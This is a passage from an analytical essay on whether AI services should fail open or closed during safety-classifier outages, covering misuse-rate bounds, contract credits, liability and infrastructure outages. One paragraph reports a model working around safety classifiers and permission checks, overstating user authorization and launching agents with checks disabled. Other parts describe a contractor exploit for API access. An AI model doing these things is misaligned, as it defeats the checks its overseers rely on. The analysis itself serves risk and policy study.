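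A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. If a share q of exchanges is harmful and each exchange is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in n exchanges is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq). This chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials with no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. Here that gives:

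q < 3 / 133,000,000, or about 2 in 100 million

For a service with ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, this bound would still allow up to 56 dangerous requests a day.

With the invented values of 5 cents for v and 0.5 for r, the upper bound on q gives a break-even harm of $4.4 million. If all 62 transcripts were harmful, the break-even harm would be about $215,000. The expected harm of a delivered weapons answer in the cost comparison was $1 million, between these two figures. Failing open is therefore cheaper if staff judged the 62 transcripts correctly, and failing closed is cheaper if they were wrong about all of them.

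A larger disaster could eliminate even the $4.4 million margin. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. That implies the event itself would cost tens of trillions, at least ten times the $1 trillion disaster in the cost comparison. With the same one-in-a-million chance of disaster per answer, the expected harm would be at least $10 million, and failing closed would be cheaper if q were near its upper bound. But q could be far below the bound, in which case failing open would be cheaper.

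### What the review could have missed

The upper bound assumes that Sonnet 5 flagged every harmful exchange. If it caught only half, the bound on q doubles and the break-even harm falls to $2.2 million. The break-even harm stays above $1 million as long as the model caught at least about a quarter of the harmful exchanges. It may have caught fewer, because a careful attacker words requests to look harmless, and wording that fools one Claude model may well fool another. Anthropic could check this by measuring what share of the red-teamers' known attempts Sonnet 5 flagged.

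Sonnet 5 also seems to have used a strict definition of harm. In public traffic, one version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, which would come to about 66,000 refusals in 133 million exchanges. Sonnet 5 flagged only 1,197 transcripts. The kind of work contractors do may explain part of the difference, but the number of flags always depends on how broadly a company defines harm. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, the number of flags fell sharply even though what users wanted had not changed.

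A dangerous project can also consist of questions that are harmless one at a time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic justifies keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days by arguing that such a pattern appears only across many requests. If Sonnet 5 judged each conversation separately, the review could have missed someone who spread a project over several weeks of short conversations. The review was also limited to the transcripts that Anthropic had kept.

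Another weakness is that staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, even though Anthropic named red-teaming as a job that a threat actor could have used to get in. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of all 378, or 38 transcripts. Reading more might not have helped much, because a red-teamer who really wants a weapon can type the same words as one who is doing the job.

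### Counting people instead of messages

The rule of three also assumes that exchanges are independent. They are not, because someone who wants a weapon will ask about it many times, while most people will never ask. Counting people instead of exchanges is safer. With no dangerous person found among 50,000, the upper bound is 3 in 50,000. If dangerous people were that common and each sent 50 harmful requests, about one exchange in a million would be harmful, some 50 times the earlier bound.

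The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. The last column uses the invented figure of $1 million in expected harm per delivered answer, so that it can be compared with the cost of failing closed, which is 5 cents per request.

| Assumption | Harmful share | Break-even harm | Cost per request of failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misuse, and the review missed nothing (upper bound) | 2 in 100 million | $4.4 million | $0.01 |
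| The same, but the review caught one harmful exchange in ten | 2 in 10 million | $440,000 | $0.11 |
| Misuse in a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts | 3 in 10 million | $350,000 | $0.14 |
| All 62 remaining transcripts were harmful | 5 in 10 million | $215,000 | $0.23 |
| Three dangerous people with 50 requests each | 1 in 1 million | $89,000 | $0.56 |

The last row probably overstates the harm. Fifty answers to one person help with a single attack, so the average harm per answer should be lower than if 50 people had each received one.

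Other estimates suggest that the review would have found nobody anyway. Even the higher estimate in Righetti's model of epidemics is that 0.06 per million science and engineering graduates would try to start one each year. If every contractor had been such a graduate, the expected number of attackers among them would have been about 0.003. A group of 50,000 is too small to be likely to include anyone that rare, so finding nobody does little to show whether Righetti's figure is too high or too low.

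Anthropic estimates the risk from novel weapons by counting well-resourced groups. Mowshowitz reports that it assumes a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used or escapes. For ten groups, these figures give Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of these estimates are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release. Either way, ten groups would send a tiny share of any provider's messages, and a sample of contractors would be unlikely to include them.

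### Contractors and the public

The classifiers on the human-feedback platforms were off because of a misconfiguration, not because anyone at Anthropic decided to fail open. There was no error message or status notice, so few of the contractors can have known. Some may have noticed that the model answered questions the public version would block, but they had no particular reason to think this was a mistake. An outage on a public service is easier to notice, and more people are looking for one.

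Contractors also differ from the public because they worked for a company that presumably knew their names and paid them, which would discourage most people from asking for a weapon. They averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over the eleven months, or eight a day, and much of that must have been assigned work. If people chose their own subject in only a tenth of the exchanges, the upper bound on q for freely chosen requests would be ten times higher, about 2 in 10 million.

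The gap was long, but traffic was modest. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users sent 133 million messages in about 75 minutes. Two monthly 43-minute outages on a service that size would let through more unscreened messages than the contractors sent in eleven months.

In one respect the gap was more dangerous than an outage. Anthropic expects an attacker without expertise to need weeks or months, and the gap gave contractors that much time.

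A newer model's own training doesn't necessarily stop more of what a missing classifier would have caught. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. In Anthropic's tests, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Claude Opus 5. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a provider places before every conversation, improved the results on claude.ai. Developers who use the model directly write their own system prompts, so r may be higher for them than for claude.ai users.

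### The API key and the revised rating

A few contractors for data-labeling vendors used an exploit on the same platforms to get an API key to Mythos Preview, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block misuse. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

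Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the contractors probably weren't building weapons, and worries more that they were collecting answers to train another model. The incident still helps estimate how many people will exploit a flaw to get unauthorized access. If "a few" means five, roughly one contractor in 10,000 did. Such people seem to be much more common than people who want a weapon.

SiliconANGLE (2026) described what may be the same incident, though the details differ. In that account, members of an online forum reportedly got into Mythos using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, helped them locate the model. If the account is right, the group put considerable effort into gaining access.

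These failures also led Anthropic to revise its estimate of past risk. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions as one of its protections, but 50,000 people it had not vetted were in effect exempt. In August it raised the February rating to low, explaining that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

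The new rating can't be used as a number in the formula because Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low". Anthropic didn't base the rating on a discovered attack, but wrote that finding the gap had increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". A provider that estimates its unscreened traffic only from known outages will probably underestimate it. Downtime of 43 minutes a month adds up to less than nine hours a year, while this misconfiguration lasted about 8,000 hours.

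### Misuse in public traffic

Some members of the public ask for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes biological misuse as one of seven categories. The broadcaster WDBO (2026) reports that unnamed users sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was to make a virus more harmful.

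These cases show that q is above zero, but they don't give a rate. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and it could describe only the misuse it had detected. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers, all the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos. Stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may explain this, but people also had less opportunity to misuse them, because Mythos was open only to selected users and Fable was on sale for only part of the period.

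Child sexual abuse material is much more common than weapons cases. Anthropic sent NCMEC an average of 83 reports a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if every check for such material failed for 43 minutes, about two or three reportable cases would get through on average. Hundreds of outages of that length might pass without a weapons case, or one person might produce several in quick succession.

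The child-safety figures also show how much counts depend on what is easy to detect. Hash matching produced most of the reports, while grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child together accounted for 193, about one a day. Grooming may be less common than sharing known images, but it is much harder to recognize. Requests for help with weapons are also hard to recognize, because they can resemble ordinary biology questions.

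Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, or about 63,000 a day. This number can't be used to estimate q, because it includes every kind of violation, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. About 398,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the bans.

### Whether attackers would notice an outage

Someone who tried a forbidden request once a day, at a random time, would have about a 3% chance of hitting a 43-minute outage in a given month. Trying more often raises that chance, but it also gets more requests flagged while the classifier is working, which gives the provider a reason to close the account. This offers some protection against people who wait for an outage, if the logging works and somebody acts on the flags.

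The protection is weaker against people who use someone else's account. In one case from the September threat report, criminals attacked other organizations for about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a company's software vendor. If a provider closes a stolen account, the thief loses little and can look for another.

Capable groups already monitor defenses automatically. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt it until it went undetected. Such a group could presumably monitor a chatbot's safeguards too. But none of these cases involves anyone waiting for a classifier to fail, and a well-resourced group may have better options, such as running an openly available model on its own computers.

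Agents may get around a broken check even when their users mean no harm. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with some in which the model started other agents with permission checks turned off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate could still be thousands of times the upper bound for biological misuse.

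When a provider promptly announces that a filter is down, honest customers can hold back unscreened answers or switch to another service, but anyone who wants to exploit the outage also learns of it. If the service has failed closed, the announcement doesn't help attackers.

A single attacker could change the result of the cost comparison. Suppose the normal rate of dangerous requests is at the upper bound from Anthropic's review. A 43-minute outage at ChatGPT's traffic would then let in about two dangerous requests among 75 million messages, and failing open would be the cheaper default at an expected harm of $1 million per answer. The two defaults would cost the same at seven or eight dangerous requests. One person who noticed the outage could send six more in a few minutes.

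## What an outage costs the provider, and who pays for the harm

The cost comparison counted everyone's losses, but the provider that chooses the outage default bears only some of them. If it refuses requests, it may owe service credits and lose sales and customers, while the harm from an unscreened answer about weapons would fall mostly on people with no connection to the company. A provider that considers only its own losses may therefore fail open when failing closed would be better for society.

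### What the contracts promise

Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% uptime for the AI models it sells on Azure, including OpenAI's. Customers get 10% off the month's bill for those models if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% off if it falls below 99%. These figures come from the December 2025 edition of Microsoft's contract. Redress Compliance's *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, a guide by consultants who negotiate with software vendors, gives the same figures. Microsoft's *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services* lists a newer edition from December 2026, but Microsoft says it doesn't change a customer's terms during the initial term of a subscription.

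The table compares these terms with Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). Bedrock is Amazon's service for using models from several developers.

| Service | Uptime promised | Credits | What counts as a failure | Deadline for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
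| Models on Azure | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% | A request that returns an error code | 60 days after the incident |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 99.5% | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | Server errors on more than 5% of valid requests, for at least five minutes | 30 days after the customer becomes eligible |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | A request that returns a 500 error code | End of the second billing cycle after the incident |

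Google promises only 95% uptime for some Gemini models, which allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. All three companies make service credits the customer's only remedy for downtime.

OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime to customers who pay extra. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* gives that figure for every model it lists, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Scale Tier for API Customers* gives it to enterprises that buy capacity in advance. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* warns that companies are signing large AI contracts on standard terms with no uptime guarantee. That warning is out of date for OpenAI's premium tiers. An OpenAI help page, *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?*, is also out of date, because it still tells customers that the company "will be publishing SLAs".

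OpenAI sells capacity that stays available during peak demand, as described in *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. If classifiers are the first part to become overloaded in a surge, as tianpan.co argues, a service that failed closed would turn these customers away during the periods when they had paid for access.

Anthropic promises much less. According to its *Service tiers*, ordinary requests get "best-effort availability". A Priority Tier targets 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it doesn't cover recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. So for most customers who buy Claude directly, a refusal during a classifier outage would not break any published uptime promise.

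Customers can also buy Claude through Bedrock, where AWS makes the uptime commitment and pays the credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes a separate 99.5% uptime target for customers who reserve capacity on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic made Claude fail closed on every cloud, AWS would bear the cost of crediting its customers for the downtime, unless the two companies had agreed to share it.

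### Which failures count

All three cloud contracts identify failures by the status code that a request returns. Codes from 500 to 599 indicate a server error. Azure returns unfiltered answers with the success code, 200, so they count as successes. A normal reply from Gemini after Model Armor fails would also count as a success, as would an unscreened answer on Bedrock. Under these terms, no provider owes anything for omitting the safety check.

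Whether a refusal counts as downtime depends on how the provider's software reports it. A refusal with a code in the 500s generally counts, but one sent as an ordinary reply with code 200, such as "I can't help with that right now", doesn't. A code in the 400s is less clear, because it normally indicates a problem with the customer's request. Azure already uses 400 when its filter blocks a prompt. Microsoft defines an error code as an indication of failure "such as" one in the 500s, so a customer could argue that a 400 caused by a filter outage should count. AWS refers to "a 500 error code", so a customer who received a 503 might have to argue that the phrase covers the whole range.

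A provider can therefore fail closed without owing credits by disguising its refusals as ordinary replies. This would remove one reason to fail open, but developers would have more trouble detecting the outage, and their users might think the model had objected to a harmless question.

Redress Compliance claims on another page that Microsoft excludes content filter outages from Azure credits. The December 2025 contract lists 14 general exclusions, including natural disasters and exhausted quotas, but content filters aren't mentioned there or in the terms for Azure's AI models. If a customer's contract did contain this exclusion, Microsoft could refuse that customer's requests during a filter outage without owing a credit.

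AWS owes nothing for downtime from "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". It might try to use this exclusion when a classifier crashes and the service fails closed, which makes the model unusable. But the model itself is still working, so a customer would have a good case for a credit.

The contracts also treat partial outages differently. Suppose a provider uses a two-stage cascade like Anthropic's and, when the second stage fails, refuses only the 5.5% of requests that the first stage flags. Microsoft averages the error rate over all the minutes in the period, so a 45-minute outage would count as about two and a half minutes. Under Google's terms, all 45 minutes would count because more than 5% of requests failed. If the first stage had flagged 4.9%, none would count. A company bound by terms like Google's would have a financial reason to keep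 the share of requests its first stage flags just under 5%, regardless of which rate is safest.

In *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think*, Dawson points out that a vendor can change a model's default safety thresholds without owing customers anything, because the service is still answering. Dawson worries that the answers may become less useful, but the vendor would also owe nothing if they skipped the safety check.

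A contract can cover more than whether the service responds. Microsoft's contract has an appendix of service levels for virus detection, spam filtering and false positives. An AI contract could similarly grant a credit for every month in which too many answers went out unscreened. If that credit were as large as the one for downtime, failing open would no longer save the provider money. Customers don't seem to be asking for this. Redress Compliance and Dawson each list terms that buyers should demand, such as faster responses and notice before a model changes, but neither list includes a guarantee that the safety check ran.

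### A step worth $100,000

If a customer on Microsoft's terms pays $1 million a month and loses 45 minutes of service in a 30-day month, the lost usage is worth about $1,040, assuming a steady rate of use. The outage reduces uptime to 99.896%, just below the promised 99.9%, so Microsoft owes a credit of $100,000, or 96 times the value of the lost usage. Microsoft would owe nothing for a 43-minute outage.

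The provider's cost of refusing requests therefore depends on how much downtime the customer has already had. In every case in the next table, the classifier fails for ten minutes, the service fails closed, and the lost usage is about $230.

| Earlier downtime in the period | Extra credit owed after ten minutes of refusals |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 35 minutes | $100,000 |
| 60 minutes | $0 |
| 425 minutes | $150,000 |

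Failing open saves the provider $100,000 in the second row and $150,000 in the last, where uptime is about to fall below 99%. In the third row, the provider already owes the customer the 10% credit, so another ten minutes of refusals costs it almost nothing. Answering questions about weapons without screening is equally dangerous in all four rows.

A provider that responded to these incentives would fail closed early in the month and switch to failing open as it approached 43 minutes of downtime. Its protection against weapons requests would then depend on unrelated faults, such as a network problem two weeks earlier. For customers who pay by use, Microsoft counts the 30 days up to and including the day an incident begins, so the downtime total doesn't reset on the first of the month.

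The step is large compared with the value of each request. If the customer pays one cent a request, the service refuses about 23,000 requests in ten minutes. Spread over those requests, the $100,000 credit comes to $4.32 each. Including the lost one-cent fee, each refusal costs the provider $4.33.

A single classifier outage can last long enough to trigger a service credit. Two of the faults that OpenAI reported in its Moderation API lasted 48 and 73 minutes. If a service under Microsoft's terms had depended on that classifier and refused every request during the fault, either fault alone would have triggered the 10% credit.

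Google's terms create much less pressure because they promise 99.5% uptime, which allows 216 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The fault in Google's filtering service in February 2026 lasted 118 minutes. Even if every minute had counted as downtime, monthly uptime would have been 99.7%, and Google would have owed no credit for it under the current terms. Google still lets requests through when Model Armor fails, so avoiding credits is probably not its main reason for doing so.

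### Credits that nobody claims

To claim a credit, an AWS customer has to open a support case with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line, list the availability for every five-minute interval below 100%, and attach logs of the failed requests. Google also requires log files. Microsoft asks for the affected resources, the number and location of affected users, and a description of the errors.

According to Redress Compliance, most claims for Azure OpenAI credits fail because customers haven't collected the data to prove the breach. It reviewed between 12 and 18 customers' commitments to Azure OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and in two cases the deadline had passed before anyone put the claim together. These are a consultancy's impressions of its own clients, and it sells help with this problem. But the paperwork is easy to get wrong, since even Redress Compliance gives the Azure deadline as two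 months after the end of the billing month. For an outage on February 1, that would be the end of April, but under Microsoft's December 2025 terms the claim is due by about April 2.

Unclaimed credits reduce the provider's incentive to fail open. If customers who account for half of a provider's revenue never claim, the expected credit in the example falls from $100,000 to $50,000, which is still 48 times the lost usage. About 99% of the credits would have to go unclaimed before the lost usage cost the provider more. Large customers are also the most likely to claim, because a $100,000 credit justifies the paperwork more easily than a $5 one.

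Some customers negotiate much larger credits. *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes a financial company that had no uptime guarantee when a four-hour outage disrupted its work. Redress Compliance then negotiated a 99.9% guarantee for it, with credits worth 30 days of fees for any future breach. On those terms, the customer in the example would get $1 million in credits for the same 45 minutes of downtime.

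### Promises about speed

Some contracts also promise a minimum speed, which can affect how long a service waits for its classifier. For customers who reserve capacity on Azure, Microsoft gives a 10% credit if the model meets its text-generation speed target in fewer than 99% of minutes. Google makes a similar promise for three Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI's *Fast mode* says that some enterprise agreements may provide credits when GPT-5.6 and earlier models miss their speed targets, but GPT-6 Astra has no such guarantee.

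An output classifier that holds back text while it catches up can lower the measured speed. This gives the provider a reason to set a short time limit, after which it treats the classifier's verdict as missing and applies the outage default. Under its terms, Google measures speed only on requests that succeed, so a slow check can lower the measured speed but a refusal cannot.

Customers care a great deal about slowness. In every incident that did measurable business damage in Redress Compliance's reviews, the service kept answering but became very slow. A provider that listened to these customers would shorten the classifier's time limit, and more requests would go without a verdict unless the provider also made the classifier faster.

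### Lost revenue

OpenAI's revenue gives a rough ceiling on the sales a large service could lose by refusing all requests during an outage. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Averaged over the quarter's 2,208 hours, that is about $4.5 million an hour, or $3.2 million for a 43-minute outage.

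The real loss would be much smaller. Most subscribers have already paid for the month and will not cancel because of a one-hour outage. A company that uses OpenAI to summarize documents overnight can start again when the service returns. If a tenth of the revenue were lost for good, the outage would cost about $450,000 an hour.

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, $4.5 million an hour is about 4 cents a message. That is the most OpenAI would lose in sales, whereas the 5 cents used for v in the cost comparison covers the combined loss to users and companies from a refusal. If only a tenth of the sales disappear, OpenAI loses less than half a cent a message, and its users bear nearly all the cost of the outage.

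### Customers who leave

A provider may worry more about losing a customer than about losing an hour's sales. The customer in the example pays $12 million a year. If a 45-minute outage made that customer one percentage point more likely to leave for a year, the expected loss would be $120,000 in revenue, more than the 10% credit.

Evidence that outages drive AI customers away is thin. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. It calls this substandard for business services and says reliability is "possibly a critical differentiator" between providers. That is an analyst's judgment about what buyers may do, and the institute sells research on reliability. The financial company in Redress Compliance's example negotiated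 better terms after a four-hour outage, but one client of a negotiating firm is unlikely to be typical.

Failing closed on a classifier that was down 0.1% of the time would have added about two hours to Anthropic's 20 hours of downtime over the same 90 days, an increase of around a tenth. Customers who had put up with the 20 hours would probably not leave over two more. They would notice those two hours much more at a provider with almost no other downtime.

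Gateways such as LiteLLM make it easy to use several providers, so a customer can move its traffic to a competitor within seconds and move it back later. The first provider loses the sale but may keep the customer. Society loses very little, because the user still gets an answer. If someone asking about weapons switches to the competitor, they will usually find a working classifier there, since two companies' classifiers seldom fail at the same time.

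### The gap between private and social cost

Failing closed is better for society when q × r × H, the expected harm from answering a request unscreened, is greater than v, the value lost by refusing it. A provider that considers only its own interests compares different amounts. Let s be the share of the harm that it expects to pay for, through lawsuits, fines or lost business, and let w be its own loss when it refuses a request. It fails closed only when:

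s × q × r × H > w

The break-even harm is therefore w / (s × q × r) for the provider and v / (q × r) for society. The ratio of the first to the second, w / (s × v), measures how far the provider's incentives differ from society's. The incentives agree when s equals w / v. For example, a provider that pays for a fifth of the harm will make the right choice if it bears a fifth of the cost of a refusal.

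Service credits distort the comparison because they add to the provider's loss (w) but not to society's loss (v). The $100,000 that the provider loses goes to the customer. Similarly, most sales that move to a competitor are a loss to the provider but not to society.

The next table gives the provider's break-even harm for catastrophic misuse. It uses the same invented values as the cost comparison, where society's break-even harm was $1 million.

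| Share of the harm the provider pays for | Refusal costs the provider 1 cent | Refusal costs it $4.33, as at the credit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | $87 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $433 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $8.7 billion |

Suppose the provider pays for 1% of the harm and each refusal costs it a cent. If each weapons answer it delivered did an expected $10 million of harm, society would be ten times better off with the provider failing closed, but the provider would still save money by failing open. Near the credit threshold, the provider would fail open unless the expected harm of each weapons answer exceeded $8.7 billion.

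In the top row, where a refusal costs the provider one cent, it would fail closed too readily. It bears all the harm but only a fifth of the cost of refusing, so it has little reason to consider the users it turns away. This could happen with offensive language. A user can post a screenshot of an insult with the company's name on it, and the embarrassment may harm the company more than the insult harmed anyone else, which would put s above 1. But a provider that lost one cent per refusal would fail closed on toxicity only if s reached 50, because each unscreened request does only a fiftieth of a cent of expected harm.

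### Liability

The credit is the customer's only remedy under the contract, but someone injured in an attack has not signed it and can still sue. US courts sometimes judge negligence with a rule much like the cost comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. If the precaution is refusing a request, its cost is v and the expected damage is q × r × H. A court that applied this rule with good estimates would hold a provider liable for failing open exactly when failing closed was better for society.

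Several things would keep the provider from paying for all the harm. The victims would have to discover that the attacker had used a particular chatbot during an outage, and then persuade a court that the answer made a difference, even though someone else committed the crime. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns. A company worth $100 billion can pay for at most a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster. If we assume, for illustration, a one-in-five chance that anyone traces the attack to the company and a one-in-two chance that a court then holds it liable, the expected share falls to at most 1%. The limit on what a company can pay matters most for the worst disasters. For damage of $20 trillion, the same company could pay at most 0.5%, even if it lost every lawsuit.

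Liability works better for smaller harms. If a service that failed open gave one person instructions for suicide, the family might well have the conversation on the person's phone, and a large company could afford any likely damages. Microsoft's published rule would also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew unfiltered answers would go out, though Microsoft could reply that it had warned the developer. If courts treated such warnings mainly as admissions, companies would have a reason to stop publishing their defaults.

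California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A provider might break its framework by failing open when a weapons classifier goes down, but only if the framework covers outages. Service credits can also exceed the maximum penalty for one violation. If customers pay a provider a total of more than $10 million a month under a 99.9% uptime guarantee with 10% credits, the provider would owe them more than $1 million for missing the guarantee if they all claimed.

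US federal law may become stricter. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could then be liable if its agent damaged another company's systems while the agent's checks were down. The draft might not help victims of a weapon made using a chatbot's answer, because the person who made it would be acting on their own.

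### Sales that Anthropic has given up

Providers sometimes accept commercial losses much larger than those from a classifier outage. A suspension in June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 off the market for a time. Each full day of the suspension removed as much service as a 43-minute outage every month for 33 months. Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales when it explained the model's safeguards after its return, so the commercial damage is hard to judge. Customers could still use other Claude models, so Anthropic presumably kept some of the revenue.

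Fable 5 returned with classifiers that still block legitimate customer requests. Anthropic gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their systems and find the weak points, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some entirely harmless requests.

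A security company that pays for Fable 5 therefore runs into refusals every working day. Anthropic could probably more easily justify refusing the same company for another 43 minutes a month. A suspension also gives a provider a reason to worry about lax safeguards even if no one wins a lawsuit. If a single instance of failing open created even a small chance of losing a flagship model for several weeks, the expected cost could exceed the credits. For the hypothetical $1 million customer, for example, a 5% chance of losing 60 days of revenue would cost as much as the 10% credit.

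In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause could be expensive, because competitors can sell their own new models in the meantime. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't always give in to commercial pressure.

Anthropic's pause on new models is weaker evidence about outages. Delaying a new model disappoints customers but doesn't break anything they have already built, whereas failing closed can stop a hospital's or a bank's software without warning. Amodei also announced the pause publicly, so Anthropic can gain some trust in return for the lost sales. A provider that quietly fails closed gets complaints from customers and no credit from anyone else. The pause also doesn't cover Anthropic's existing models,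 which it continues to sell and whose classifiers can still go down.

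## What outages in internet infrastructure show, and how far redundancy helps

AI companies publish little about what their services did when a classifier went down, but internet infrastructure companies publish more about their outages. Several of their worst recent outages started in software that checks traffic for bots, attacks or overuse. Afterwards, their engineers had to decide whether the traffic should have gone through without the check.

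### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies and screens out attacks on their sites. Its Bot Management product is a machine-learning classifier that scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. Website owners use the score to decide which bots to block.

On November 18, 2025, a faulty data file for this classifier stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions had filled the file with duplicate entries. The classifier normally used about 60 features (the traits it bases a score on), and the software allowed up to 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software that routes traffic crashed instead of rejecting the file. Traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours, and the last systems recovered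 after nearly six. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing such failures, puts the main outage at two hours and ten minutes.

Different parts of the network responded to the fault in different ways:

- Cloudflare's newer routing software returned errors, so it failed closed.
- Its older routing software kept traffic moving but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors.
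- Access, a product that controls who can log in to a company's applications, refused most new logins but left people who were already logged in alone.
- Email kept arriving, with less accurate spam detection.

The first two look accidental. The older software, for example, replaced a missing score with a real one, much as Gemini CLI turned a missing verdict into an approval.

The December 5 outage began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers increased how much of each request its firewall could examine, then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. They turned the tool off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Nobody had used the killswitch on that type of rule before, and using it exposed a bug that had been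 in the code for years. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare called its fail-closed logic "incorrectly applied" and promised to replace it. If a configuration file was corrupt or out of range, the new software would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. The company said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

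In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its systems now try to use the last working configuration, which it calls failing stale. If they can't, each product fails open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Bot Management fails open.

An AI provider could also fail stale by keeping last week's version of its classifier ready. The old classifier might miss the newest jailbreaks, but it would still check each new request, unlike a service that reused old results. This helps only when an update caused the fault, because if the classifier's servers have lost power, the old version won't run either.

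Cloudflare's experience also complicates the argument that failing closed shortens outages because people notice them. In both outages, its security systems kept engineers from reaching the tools needed for the repair. Cloudflare has since created backup logins for 18 key services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 staff. An AI provider could have a similar problem if its engineers use its own model to find bugs and the broken classifier has stopped that model.

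### Google Cloud, June 2025

Every request to Google Cloud passes through Service Control, which checks that the sender is authorized and within quota, the limit on how much a customer can use. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on how this system failed on June 12, 2025. Google had added a new quota check two weeks earlier, releasing it region by region, but nothing triggered the new code until a policy with blank fields entered the database. The policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

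Google (2025) reports that the outage lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, including the Gemini API. Engineers restored service by bypassing the quota check, in effect making it fail open manually. Most regions recovered within two hours, but Iowa took longer because the quota database there became overloaded.

Google plans to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails. This makes sense for quotas, since a few hours of overuse does limited damage. But Service Control also handles authorization, and the plan doesn't specify which checks will fail open. Google presumably doesn't intend the authorization check to do so, since strangers could then read a customer's files whenever it was down.

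The outage also took down the infrastructure behind Google's public status page, which delayed the first notice by about an hour. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and stopped as well. An alarm for missing classifier verdicts could fail the same way if it ran on the same servers as the classifier.

### Defaults set by function

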